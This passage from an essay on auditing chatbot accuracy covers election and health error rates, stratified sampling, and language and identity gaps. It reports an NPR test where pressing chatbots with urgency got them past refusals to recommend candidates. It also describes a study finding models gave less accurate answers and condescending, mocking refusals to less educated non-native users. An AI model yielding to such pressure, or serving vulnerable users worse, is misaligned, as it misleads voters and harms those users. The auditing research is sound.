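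Some descriptions of the study made its questions sound more ordinary than they were. BMJ's *Substantial amount of medical information provided by popular chatbots inaccurate and incomplete* (2026) called them "clear evidence based questions." CIDRAP's headline, *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, referred to medical questions in general. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) called this study and another one "real-world tests", though it added that the questions covered subjects often distorted by misinformation. The study's rate of bad answers depends on its mix of fields, so it can't show that half of all medical answers from chatbots are bad, as someone who read only these phrases might conclude. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition, so more questions about nutrition would have raised the rate.

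The figure is also out of date. The answers date from February 2025 and came from models such as Gemini 2.0 and Grok 2, which newer ones have since replaced. Hedrih lists the ChatGPT model as 3.5, which was already more than two years old by then.

### The 2026 midterm study

Researchers at Dewey Digital, working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, tried to use questions voters really ask. Gardner explains that they took the exact wording of popular searches from Google autocomplete, which suggests ways to finish a search as someone types. They put these questions to seven AI tools, including two of Google's AI search features, and had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races by late October. The questions covered candidates' records and policies, who was likely to win, and how to vote.

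The error rate was much higher for questions about how to vote than for the whole set. Of the October answers about voting logistics, 13.9% were wrong, while 5.1% of answers to all questions contained a clear factual error. The two measures may not be identical, but the gap is large enough to suggest that an overall rate would have hidden the worst results on the most consequential topic. About four in ten of the wrong voting answers, or 5.9% of all voting answers, could have misled a voter.

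The tools also differed so much that the overall rate of 13.9% describes none of the seven well. On voting questions, Claude was wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten, although Anthropic objected that part of the study used its API. If each tool supplied the same number of answers, the other four averaged about 7%.

NPR's story of November 2, 2026 combined these results with its own adversarial test. According to Bot Mutiny, NPR's reporters posed as three New York voters and asked five chatbots to recommend candidates. All five refused at first. The reporters then said they were in a hurry, and after two or three prompts, every chatbot except Gemini had given a list of candidates to at least two of the three voters.

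OpenAI called NPR's experiment "not representative of how most voters use ChatGPT." That is a reasonable objection to treating the experiment as a measure of ordinary use, but the experiment does show that a user in a hurry can get past the refusals. The objection barely applies to the 13.9% figure, which came from common searches. Readers could easily take it as a reply to both findings because they appeared in the same story.

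### Finding out what people ask

Chatbot companies have the best records of what people ask. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 conversations from one week and estimated that 5.75% of US conversations in the Claude app touched on politics, public policy or social issues. About 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting, and in about 0.01%, users asked whom or what to vote for.

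These shares can change quickly. The sample came from late September, and Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day, more than 5% of US conversations were about elections or voting, about ten times the earlier share. It also reports that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures, so demand may be higher than the 0.01% average in the contests that get the least news coverage.

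A company's figures cover only its own users, who may differ from other people. The company also decides how to define the topics and which results to publish. Anthropic, for example, cited the 0.01% figure in response to NPR's test. The figure is relevant, but outsiders can't check it.

Some marketing firms buy or collect conversations from panels of users. Evertune's *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms* uses a panel with more than 150 million conversations. For August, it reports about 650,000 prompts a week about Republicans or Democrats and about 40,000 about the midterms, which may be part of the 650,000. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* presented the 650,000 as an estimate of all questions about politics, which is a broader category. People in these panels may differ from other chatbot users, and a Democratic-aligned public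 relations firm commissioned Evertune's research.

A panel can still help an auditor decide how much weight to give each chatbot. Evertune found that 70% to 85% of people who asked about the parties or the midterms used ChatGPT. If ChatGPT supplied 75% of the voting answers and the other six tools shared the rest equally, the midterm study's 13.9% would fall to about 11%. This adjustment is rough because people also see Google's AI summaries in search results without opening a chatbot.

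Public chat collections let auditors read whole conversations. For WildChat, one of the best known, researchers offered people free access to ChatGPT models if they agreed to share their chats. Such collections preserve typing mistakes, vague wording and follow-up questions, which summary statistics leave out. But the people who found the service were probably more technical than most, and users who know that researchers will publish their chats may avoid asking about an illness or a debt. WildChat's original chats date from 2023 and 2024, so auditors can learn little from them about what people ask now.

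Search data is more current and covers far more people. Its main weakness is that people may use search engines and chatbots differently. Someone might type "voter registration deadline ohio" into Google but tell a chatbot that they moved last month, have no driver's license and want to know whether they can still vote. Autocomplete is also limited because it shows which searches are popular but not how popular each one is.

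Surveys can reach people who use any chatbot, or none, but respondents may forget what they asked or not realize they were using AI. A poll described in the newsletter Anchor Change asked voters who had used AI for political information, or might, what they would use it for. The top answers were summarizing news or political topics (44%) and checking claims (43%). Only 9% of voters in the poll said they had ever used AI to learn about politics or make a voting decision, so many of the answers probably describe what people imagine doing.

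An auditor can use company or panel data to estimate how common each topic is, then take the wording of the questions from public chats and searches. The wording matters because chatbots tend to be less accurate when a question contains a false premise or gives no answers to choose from. Single questions also miss part of real use. De la Fuente and colleagues point out that people add personal details and ask follow-up questions, especially when arguing for a claim they believe.

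### Sampling by topic

A random sample of questions from real use will include very few on rare topics. If 0.5% of questions are about voting, a random sample of 2,000 will contain about ten of them. With ten questions, an auditor would have a 22% chance (0.86¹⁰) of finding no errors in a chatbot that gets 14% of voting questions wrong.

The solution is to treat topics like the languages in the earlier example, testing enough questions on each and then weighting the results by real use. Statisticians call this stratified sampling. Oversampling means testing more questions on a topic than its share of real use requires. The auditor in the following invented example oversamples voting and health.

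| Topic | Share of real questions | Questions tested | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 0.5% | 400 | 56 | 14% (±3.4 points) |
| Health | 9.5% | 600 | 60 | 10% (±2.4 points) |
| Everything else | 90% | 1,000 | 50 | 5% (±1.4 points) |

The chatbot gave 166 wrong answers to 2,000 questions, or 8.3%, but this overstates how often people get wrong answers because hard topics make up half the test. Weighted by real use, the error rate is 0.005 × 14 + 0.095 × 10 + 0.90 × 5, or about 5.5%. If the auditor picked the questions within each topic at random, its margin of error is

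$$1.96\sqrt{\sum_h \frac{W_h^2\, r_h(1-r_h)}{n_h}}$$

where $W_h$ is topic *h*'s share of real questions, $r_h$ is its error rate and $n_h$ is the number of questions tested. The result is 1.2 percentage points. A simple random sample of 2,000 would have given 1.0 points, so oversampling makes the overall rate only slightly less precise, and in return the auditor gets a usable rate for voting.

The auditor should publish the error rate for voting questions separately, because it hardly affects the overall rate. Suppose voting's share of questions rises from 0.5% to 5% on Election Day, as it roughly did for Claude. The overall error rate rises by less than half a percentage point. But if the app handles ten million conversations a day and 5.9% of its voting answers could mislead someone, the number of people at risk that day rises from about 3,000 to about 30,000.

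The shares of real use are estimates, so the auditor should check how much an error in them would change the overall error rate. If health made up 5% of questions instead of 9.5%, the overall error rate in the example would be 5.3%, and if it made up 15%, the rate would be 5.8%. A rough estimate of the share is good enough in this case. If the chatbot were wrong on half of all health questions, going from 5% to 15% would raise the overall rate by about 4.5 points, and the auditor would need a more precise estimate.

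Weighting can't make up for kinds of questions the auditor never asked. NewsGuard tests only prompts about false claims, so no set of weights can turn its 35% into an error rate for ordinary news questions. The same is true within a topic. If all 400 voting questions were about recently changed laws, the 14% would be too high for voting questions in general, even if the auditor knew exactly what share of real use was about voting.

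## Whether some groups get less accurate answers

A chatbot that is wrong 10% of the time overall could be wrong 5% of the time for three-quarters of its users and 25% of the time for the rest. An auditor has to compare groups to detect such a gap, but this is difficult because groups ask different questions and sometimes need different answers to the same question.

### Group gaps and their look-alikes

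A group gap is the difference between two groups' error rates on equivalent questions. In the notation of the earlier formula, with the version and date left out, the gap between groups *a* and *b* is

$$\text{gap} = \sum_{q} w_q\,(p_{a,q} - p_{b,q})$$

The group gap uses the same weights $w_q$ for both groups, so a difference in what they ask can't affect it. Suppose a chatbot gets 14% of voting questions and 5% of other questions wrong, whoever asks. If voting makes up 10% of one group's questions and 40% of another's, their error rates are 5.9% and 8.6%. The second group gets wrong answers more often, which is worth reporting, but the group gap is zero. The company could remove the difference in error rates by improving its answers about voting, without doing anything specific to that group.

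Questions are equivalent if a chatbot that treated everyone alike would be equally likely to get them right. Identical wording does not guarantee this. For example, the correct answer to "When can I start drawing my pension?" depends on the person's age, so the answer key needs an entry for each age. A translated question can be equivalent to the original as long as the translation isn't vaguer.

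Two groups can also get different answers that are both defensible. *Same question, different history* (2026) examined disputes over who invented a technology and found that the name a model gives can depend on the language of the question. A student who asks in Portuguese who invented the airplane may read about the Brazilian aviator Alberto Santos-Dumont, while one who asks in English may not see his name. As with other disputed questions, an auditor can leave such a question out or require every answer to mention the dispute.

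### Consistency is not accuracy

Consistency tests compare a chatbot's answers with one another, so they don't need an answer key. But they can't show which answers are true, so a chatbot that gives everyone the same wrong deadline would pass.

In *ConsistencyAI*, Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested the consistency of 25 models in November 2025. They asked each model for five facts on each of 15 topics, such as abortion access and the US trade deficit. They repeated each request for 100 invented people, drawn from a collection that matches the US population in age, sex, education and occupation. Software scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 for identical. The average was 0.86, and models ranged from 0.67 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Grok 4.

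Since answers vary even when the same person asks twice, Banyas and colleagues also sent each model the same request from the same invented person 100 times. For 20 of the 25 models, answers to different people were less similar to each other than these repeated answers were. When the researchers compared only the organizations and other names mentioned in the answers, they found this difference in just 14 models, which could easily be chance. The repeated requests also covered only one topic, genetically modified food, so they are a weak baseline for the other 14 topics.

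The reported differences were mostly in the choice of facts. When asked whether the US–Mexico border is secure, Qwen3-Max began some answers with border enforcement and others with geography. The users who got enforcement first had an average age of 39, compared with 21 for those who got geography first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave minors simpler explanations, such as comparing border documents to a library card, which is probably an improvement for a child. Two answers can each give five true facts about the border and have few in common, so a low similarity score doesn't mean that anyone was misinformed.

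Averages can also hide inconsistency. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) tested four models on 433 engineering questions in two languages. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each scored about the same in both languages. But every model answered between 13.6% and 19.6% of the questions correctly in one language and wrongly in the other, and the gains and losses nearly canceled out. Some of these answers would probably also have changed if the researchers had repeated the question in the same language. An auditor should therefore repeat each question within a language before attributing differences to the language.

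### News questions in six languages

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared how accurately chatbots answer questions about same-day news in six languages. From February 9 to 22, 2026, they collected each day's top stories from the BBC's services in English (for the US and Canada), Arabic, French (for Africa), Hindi, Russian and Turkish. They used Gemini 3 Flash to write 25 multiple-choice questions per service per day, with five options each, about details in the stories such as a figure, a place or a quote. They put all 2,100 questions to six chatbots through their APIs, with web search on, and got 12,600 answers.

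The chatbots correctly answered 88% of the questions about the stories, usually within a day of publication. Accuracy was between 88.9% and 91.3% in five of the languages, but only 79.3% in Hindi. Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, so one weak system can't explain the difference.

The Hindi result is not strictly a gap between groups, because the Hindi questions were not equivalent to those in other languages. Each BBC service has its own journalists and stories. The Hindi service published more about local events, transportation and education, and the chatbots did worse on these topics in every language. When Suzgun and colleagues compared questions on the same topic, the difference shrank but did not disappear.

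Their test without web search gives a better reason to think that Hindi speakers are worse served. From memory and informed guessing, the chatbots got 51% to 61% of the English questions right and close to 60% of the Hindi ones, so the Hindi questions were not harder to guess. But search helped less in Hindi, raising GPT-5's score by only 15 points, compared with 31 in English. The chatbots seem to have had more trouble finding the Hindi stories than understanding the questions. Part of this trouble may come from the test itself, because the researchers sent every question from US servers, and search engines adjust their results to the user's location.

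Search was also the main source of errors overall. Three language models sorted the 1,497 wrong answers into eight types by majority vote. In 38.8% of these answers, the chatbot had not found relevant material, and in 32.7% it had found a related source with different details. Only 3.3% came from misreading the right source. All three models agreed on just 54.5% of the errors, so the exact shares are uncertain, but search problems were so much more common than other errors that some misclassification would hardly affect the conclusion.

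The high scores depend partly on the multiple-choice format. On April 6, the researchers asked one day's questions both with and without the five options. Without them, accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71%, with drops of 11 to 22 points for individual chatbots, although their ranking stayed the same. Lucky guesses explain only part of the difference, because a chatbot that could answer 71% of the questions without options and picked at random for the rest would score 77%. The options probably also helped by showing a chatbot when the figure it had found was not the one asked for, a hint that is missing when someone types a question into an app.

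Scores fell much further when a question contained a mistake. For four days, the researchers changed one detail in the English questions and added a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer." On the unaltered questions, the four chatbots in this test had scored between 88% and 96%.

| Chatbot | Correct, all six languages | Correct, false premise (English) | Noticed the false premise |
|---|---|---|---|
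| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | Not tested | Not tested |

Some of these failures are more serious than others. One article said that, according to the Center for Progressive Reform, the White House had begun or completed 53% of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government. The altered question credited the figure to the Heritage Foundation, so "53%" counted as wrong, though a reader given that answer would have learned the right number. Another question was about the survivors of an avalanche, but one of the options described the people who had died.

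Because this test was only in English, it can't show whether false premises cause more trouble in some languages than in others. But people who know little about a story probably include false premises in their questions more often. If so, they would get more wrong answers even from a chatbot that treated everyone alike.

### When English sources give another figure

One Hindi question was about India's share of the world's merchant sailors. The BBC Hindi article gave 7%, while English maritime sources gave 10–12%, and the researchers counted answers based on the English sources as wrong. They call such answers "smart wrong" because the answers match the chatbot's source and would be defensible as general knowledge.

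The answer of 10–12% is false if the question was about what BBC Hindi had reported. If the question was about the actual share, the article is only one source among several, and the two figures may describe different years or count different kinds of sailors. To check the share, an auditor would need to define "merchant sailor", choose a year and find a body that keeps the count. Without these, the question doesn't belong in an answer key, and the auditor can record only that the answers differ.

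In the study, answers that relied on a related source with different details made up 38.5% of the Hindi errors. If an auditor accepted all such answers in every language, the Hindi error rate would fall from 20.7% to 12.7%, and the average for the other five languages from 10.1% to 7.0%. The difference would shrink from about 10.5 points to 5.7. Even on this generous assumption, the error rate in Hindi would be nearly twice the average for the other languages.

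The assumption is probably too generous. Some of these answers gave a figure for the wrong thing, such as crude oil imports when the question was about all imports, and those answers are false whichever source is used. Also, someone who asks in Hindi about a story in that day's news usually wants the details of that story. But the sailors example shows that part of the published difference measures disagreement with the BBC.

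Suzgun and colleagues argue that the chatbots rely on English sources for Indian news. They point out that English Wikipedia was the most cited website for Hindi questions, but it supplied only 3.1% of the citations, against 2.2% for Aaj Tak, the leading Hindi-language outlet. The errors they describe are better evidence for this than the citation counts.

### The same election questions in English and Spanish

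The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's study of election answers comes closer to measuring a real difference in accuracy between groups, because it used translations of the same questions. In June 2026, De la Fuente and colleagues collected 1,200 answers in each language from six models, including 900 to ordinary questions about how to vote.

| Answers to ordinary questions | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
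| Accurate and complete | 71% | 55% |
| Outdated or inaccurate | 12% | 18% |

The gap between groups is 6 percentage points if only false or outdated statements count as errors, and 16 if incomplete answers count too. Chance could produce a difference of about 3 points in the error rate between samples of this size, or somewhat more because the same questions recur across models. Every model did worse in Spanish. The share of answers that were accurate and complete fell from 89% to 82% for GPT-5.5 and from 61% to 38% for Meta's Muse Spark.

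Most of the extra failures in Spanish were omissions, such as a missing deadline or an incomplete list of accepted identification. The Spanish answers were about as long as the English ones, so length does not explain the omissions. For "¿Puedo votar por correo?" (Can I vote by mail?), 42% of answers were accurate and complete, 35 percentage points lower than in English. Literal translation also caused confusion, for example between polling places and county election offices.

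Search may be part of the cause here as well. About 3% of English answers and one in six Spanish answers had no links to sources, which probably means the model didn't search. Among Spanish answers to the ordinary questions, fewer than one in ten of those without links were complete. If one in six of these answers also lacked links, about 64% of those with links were accurate and complete. Missing searches could then account for roughly half of the 16-point gap, unless the models skipped the search mainly on questions they would have answered badly anyway.

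Analysts could have judged Spanish answers more harshly, so the team reviewed 300 answers side by side, choosing the questions where the two languages' marks differed most. This is a good way to catch gaps caused by the marking, but unlike a random sample, it would miss any that the marking hid.

The language gap almost vanished for leading questions based on false claims, with the models rejecting the claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones. In an earlier NewsGuard test of ten chatbots, however, Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025), in *AI Misinformation Monitor*, reported more false claims in Russian, Chinese and Spanish than in English, and failure rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese. The failure rates include refusals, so they don't measure how often people read something false. The two tests also covered different subjects, and the many fact-checks of American election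 rumors can help models in either language.

The Spanish results may already be out of date for ChatGPT. In October, OpenAI announced in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that the app now includes voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works in several languages. De la Fuente and colleagues had tested OpenAI's model four months earlier, through an API rather than the app.

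### Separating language from country

A person in Lagos who asks about Nigeria in Yoruba might get a worse answer because of the language or because of the subject. To separate the two, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026), in *NaijaFacts*, varied them independently. Nigerian experts wrote 100 questions about population and health statistics, such as the national fertility rate. The researchers asked each one about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, in English, Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. The average share of correct answers in English and Yoruba was:

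| Country asked about | English | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 27% |
| United Kingdom | 49% | 28% |
| Nigeria | 20% | 11% |

Afolabi and colleagues conclude that country matters far more than language, because accuracy in English is 30 points lower on questions about Nigeria than on questions about the US or UK, while switching from English to Yoruba lowers accuracy on Nigerian questions by only 9 points. But models get only 20% of the Nigerian questions right in English, so their accuracy could fall by at most 20 points. In relative terms, switching to Yoruba reduces correct answers by nearly half for all three countries, and asking in English about Nigeria instead of the US or UK reduces them by 60%, so country still matters more, but by a much smaller margin.

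The conclusion is better supported for the strongest models. GPT-5.6 answered 28% of the Nigerian questions correctly in English and 22% in Yoruba, while the three best models scored between 66% and 79% on American and British questions. Letting the models answer questions in Nigerian languages in English barely changed the results, so difficulty writing in those languages did not explain the low scores.

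A Londoner who asks about Nigerian fertility will probably get the same wrong answer as someone in Lagos, so the country difference is not a gap between groups of users. It still affects Nigerians more because they ask about Nigeria more often. To fix it, a company would have to give the model better Nigerian data, and better translation would do little.

These results apply to questions about official statistics, which the models answered mostly from what they had learned in training. An app that searches the web could do much better. Also, 81 of the Nigerian questions came from a single survey report, so a model that had learned that report would have scored far higher. The researchers then tested their best model on questions about all 54 African countries, and it correctly answered 26% of those about statistics, but 96% of those about culture and 98% of those about politics.

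Other language gaps also depend heavily on the model. *KatotohananQA* (2025) translated a well-known set of questions about common misconceptions into Filipino. On average, models scored 95% in English and 84% in Filipino, but GPT-5 scored the same in both. An auditor should therefore report language gaps for each chatbot separately.

### Invented biographies

People also differ in ways a chatbot can only infer, such as education or where they grew up. To test whether these differences affect accuracy, an auditor can simulate a user by adding an invented identity or chat history to the question and leaving the rest unchanged.

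In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested whether GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B give some groups less accurate answers. They placed a short biography before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions, 817 about common misconceptions and 1,000 about school science. The biographies described people with more or less education, native and non-native speakers of English, and people from different countries. As a control, they also asked every question without a biography.

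On the misconception questions, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers. On the science questions, the drops were smaller, and GPT-4's were not statistically significant. Accuracy dropped most for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers. Country mattered less for well-educated users. Among them, Claude was less accurate for those from Iran, while GPT-4 and Llama showed essentially no differences between the US, Iran and China.

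Claude refused to answer less educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.61% for the control. Accuracy here meant correct answers as a share of all questions, so the extra refusals could lower Claude's score by up to 7 percentage points even if it made no more false statements. Many refusals were insulting. The researchers found condescending or mocking language, including imitations of broken English, in about 44% of the responses they checked for less educated users.

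These figures are out of date because companies have long since replaced the models. Newer tests have mostly measured something other than accuracy. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) tested 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 190,911 variants of real requests for writing help, with different levels of English fluency. The models didn't copy users' spelling mistakes, but the least fluent requests got noticeably worse responses. This is a real disadvantage for people who write imperfect English, but it can't confirm the 2024 result, because a response such as a badly organized letter can be worse without containing a factual error.

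### Names, writing style and stated identity

*Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common method for such tests, called situated interaction auditing. It distinguishes three kinds of cue: names and other surface markers that let a model guess who the user is; writing style, including dialect, grammar and formality; and identities the user states outright, such as by saying "I go to church."

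Their rules for a fair comparison start with using the same request, word for word, so that only the cue can explain a difference. When the cue is writing style, the auditor has to change the wording but should keep the meaning. Cues should be ones that real users give, and auditors should test them both separately and together, because a real person has a name, a style and a history at once. Where possible, the test should run over several messages, as people's conversations do. Auditors should measure several outcomes and choose them beforehand, since anyone who checks enough measures will find a difference in one of them by chance.

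Abeliuk and colleagues tried the method on requests for advice in Spanish, using Chilean names associated with high or low social status. The overall effects were small. In job advice, GPT-4o mini wrote more positively to people with high-status names, while Qwen 2.5 wrote more positively to those with low-status names. The newer Qwen 3.6 showed no significant difference in tone. The researchers did not check the advice for factual errors.

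Different cues for the same group can also give opposite results. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice, sent to GPT-5.2 and two small open models. The requests signaled whether the user was Black or white through names, dialect, earlier conversations or a direct statement. In eight of nine combinations of model and topic, at least one cue favored Black users and another favored white users, both by more than chance would explain. In 32% of cases, a single cue gave a different result from the majority of cues on which group did better.

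One reason is that cues differ in strength. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to infer the user's race, it identified Black users 99% of the time from a direct statement, 9% to 36% of the time from names, about 10% from dialect and less than 2% from earlier conversations. A test that uses earlier conversations may therefore find no racial gap because the model hasn't inferred the users' race.

Cues also change the text in other ways. The dialect version used simpler sentences, and earlier conversations made the prompt longer and brought in new topics. One of the small models, OLMo 2, never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet its answers changed more with dialect than the other two models' answers did. The wording must have caused those changes. People who write that way get different answers either way, but an auditor would be wrong to report the difference as a response to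 race.

### Are the invented users caricatures?

Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their generated biographies are exaggerated and may have inflated the results. Real users rarely introduce a science question with a biography in broken English. A model might treat such an introduction as a request to play along, which would explain some of the mockery.

Some evidence supports this objection. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compared six kinds of cue and found that very explicit ones, which may also be unnatural, produced stronger bias than subtler ones. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) used plain labels such as "female", "male" or "Asian" with exam questions and found mostly small differences in accuracy. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, scored 6 points lower in philosophy with the female label than with the male one, and 1 point higher in marketing. But these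 labels covered sex and ethnicity, and the largest drops in 2024 were for education and fluency.

Realistic cues can still change answers. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, replaced the biographies with real conversations that 1,396 people had with chatbots. They put each conversation before questions about medicine, law, government benefits, politics and salaries, and compared the answers that two open models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, gave to different groups of users. On some subjects, more than half of the questions got significantly different answers for Black and white users, or for women and men.

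A statistically significant difference can be tiny when the sample is this large. The average shifts in yes-or-no answers for gender and ethnicity were around 0.1 or less in log odds, a scale for comparing probabilities. A shift of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points on a question that a model answers "yes" half the time. Kearney and colleagues also chose the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, where a small shift is most likely to change the answer.

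This research measured consistency rather than accuracy, but the two are closely related on a yes-or-no question with one correct answer. If a model says "yes" to 60% of one group and 55% of another, the share of wrong answers must be 5 percentage points higher for one of the groups. Without an answer key, nobody can tell which group that is. One group might also get less accurate answers on half the questions and more accurate answers on the other half, leaving no gap overall.

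The caricature objection is therefore a good reason to distrust the size of the 2024 gaps, but it doesn't show that chatbots treat real users alike. None of these studies combined realistic cues, a current consumer app and a verified answer key. An auditor could combine all three by putting real chat histories before factual questions, repeating each question with the same history to measure random variation, and marking the answers without seeing the history. The people who wrote those histories may still differ from a chatbot's other users. Recruiting people to ask the questions from their own accounts can reduce this problem.

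## Sampling real users

In a field test, real people ask a chatbot the auditor's questions through their own accounts. These accounts have real saved memories, settings and past chats, which a simulated user can only imitate. But the error rate depends on who takes part, and the people who are easiest to recruit may get better or worse answers than everyone else.

### Adults, users and conversations

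For an audit, a sample of people is representative if, apart from chance, they get wrong answers as often as the target population. Matching the population on age and sex is enough only if people of the same age and sex get equally accurate answers. Accuracy may depend more on users' language, their habits of phrasing, the chatbot's stored memories and whether they pay for a subscription, most of which censuses don't record.

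The auditor also has to decide whether to describe adults, chatbot users or conversations. Suppose that of 100 adults, 50 never use a chatbot, 40 use one a little and 10 use one all day.

| Group | Adults | Questions per person per week | All questions | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-users | 50 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Light users | 40 | 5 | 200 | 12% |
| Heavy users | 10 | 80 | 800 | 7% |

The average user gets wrong answers 11% of the time (0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 7). But heavy users ask four-fifths of the questions, so 8% of all answers are wrong (0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 7). If the errors are independent, nearly every heavy user and 47% of light users get at least one wrong answer during the week. Together, these users make up 29% of all adults.

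An auditor who recruits chatbot users and gives each of them the same number of questions estimates the 11%. To estimate the 8%, the auditor has to weight each person's results by how much they use the chatbot. The 29% is a poor measure of accuracy because it rises whenever people use chatbots more, though it may interest a health ministry.

### Random selection, quotas and weights

In a random sample, every member of the target population has a known chance of selection. No public register of chatbot users exists, so an auditor would have to contact random households and ask who uses a chatbot, which is slow and expensive. Most researchers instead recruit from online panels, whose members have signed up to take part in studies for pay. The researchers often set quotas for how many people to take from each group and fill them with whoever volunteers first.

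Suppose half of a chatbot's users are under 50. An auditor invites 500 randomly chosen users from each age group to ask the chatbot about pensions. Only 300 younger and 100 older people take part, and 18 of the younger and 14 of the older ones get a wrong answer. The unweighted error rate is 32 out of 400, or 8%. But older people make up half the users and only a quarter of the sample, so the auditor counts each older person twice and each younger person as two-thirds of a person. The weighted error rate is 10%. With a quota of 200 people per age group, the auditor would have expected 10% without weighting.

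Neither method accounts for the 400 older people who ignored the invitation. If they are less used to chatbots and would have got wrong answers 20% of the time, the true rate is 18.8% for older users and 12.4% overall. The auditor could not detect this from the 400 completed tests. The auditor can at least publish how many people were invited and compare those who took part at once with those who needed several reminders, since late participants may resemble the people who never replied.

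Panel members probably use chatbots more than most people do. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated but Routinely Approved*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) surveyed 500 workers on Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and 63% said they used ChatGPT at least weekly. In Pew's survey of US adults in February 2026, only 49% said they used chatbots at all. The comparison is rough because most people in the pool the 500 came from lived in the United Kingdom.

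### Eight hundred people and their own accounts

Auditors often send questions through an API to a model that has no information about the person asking. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users through Prolific to find out how much this matters. Each person logged in, pasted 13 prompts into the chatbot, each in a new chat, and copied the answers into a survey. The researchers also sent the prompts repeatedly to the same two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through their APIs.

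On all nine prompts that asked for recommendations, such as five movies or five college majors, answers from people's own accounts varied more than answers from the API. When asked to suggest companies the user might like, the API named Tesla 93% of the time and Patagonia 91%, compared with 35% and 37% in people's own accounts.

Another two prompts asked whether an everyday excuse was ethically acceptable, and only the last two tested knowledge. These last two were multiple-choice questions from a college medicine test, one about a DNA mutation and one about blood pressure. Their answers varied more across people's accounts than through the API. On one question, the accounts between them returned all four options, including options the API never returned.

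The results are good evidence that an API test can miss answers that real people receive, but much weaker evidence about accuracy. Recommendations have no single correct answer, so variety in them isn't an error and may be what users want. Wang and colleagues also picked the knowledge questions because the models already gave varying answers to them through the API. User accounts and the API would probably give the same answer to a question such as what the capital of France is. Two questions chosen this way can't show how much the error rate would change across everything people ask.

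The cause of the variation is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues attribute it to personalization, but the apps also add their own instructions and features, which would affect even a user with no history. An auditor could separate the two by asking the same app the same questions from new accounts. Some of the variation may come from copying. The researchers checked 50 of the chat links that participants supplied. Of the 32 usable links, 27 showed a proper answer to the right question, four contained earlier conversation despite the instruction to start afresh, and one had substantively incorrect content.

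The sample had equal quotas of Black women, Black men, white women and white men, which suits comparisons between those groups. It was not meant to represent the country, and Black Americans make up a far larger share of it than of the population. Of the 1,606 people who started, only 800 finished. Some were reluctant to log in or create an account, and others got frustrated with slow replies, so those who finished were probably more comfortable with chatbots than those who didn't. ChatGPT users were told to turn on memory and invited to fill in their personal settings, so some may have received more personalized answers than usual.

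Having people paste in hundreds of questions would have cost too much, so the researchers used simulated users for a larger test of 514 knowledge questions. They gave ten users invented profiles and ten others chat histories taken from strangers in WildChat, a public collection of chats. Scores varied more between these users than between repeated API runs, and every simulated Gemini user scored below Gemini's worst ordinary run. The variation was comparable to the 3.7 points separating the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard, so a ranking based on API tests might not hold for people with chat histories.

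On 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini gave the simulated users with histories at least one answer that had not appeared in ten ordinary runs. This figure is harder to interpret, because ten more ordinary runs would also have produced new answers. If a model gives a particular wrong answer 5% of the time, there is a 24% chance that the answer will be absent from the first ten runs and appear in the next ten. The lower scores for Gemini are more convincing, since repetition alone would not move every score in the same direction.

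### What 10,400 answers are worth

If 800 people each submit 13 prompts, the auditor gets 10,400 answers, but these contain less information than answers from 10,400 different people. One person's answers share a language, a subscription and the chatbot's stored memories of that person, so the auditor can partly predict the rest after seeing a few. For example, if a stored note makes the chatbot simplify everything, the chatbot may leave out important details in several of the 13 answers.

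The within-person correlation, written ρ, measures how much more alike two answers from one person are than two answers from different people. It is 0 if they are no more alike and 1 if all of a person's answers are right or all are wrong. With *N* answers in total and *m* from each person, a version of the formula for panels of model judges gives the number of independent answers that would be equally informative:

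$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With 10,400 answers, 13 per person, and a correlation of 0.1 between answers from the same person, the effective sample size is 10,400 / 2.2, or about 4,700. For an error rate of 10%, this raises the margin of error from 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points.

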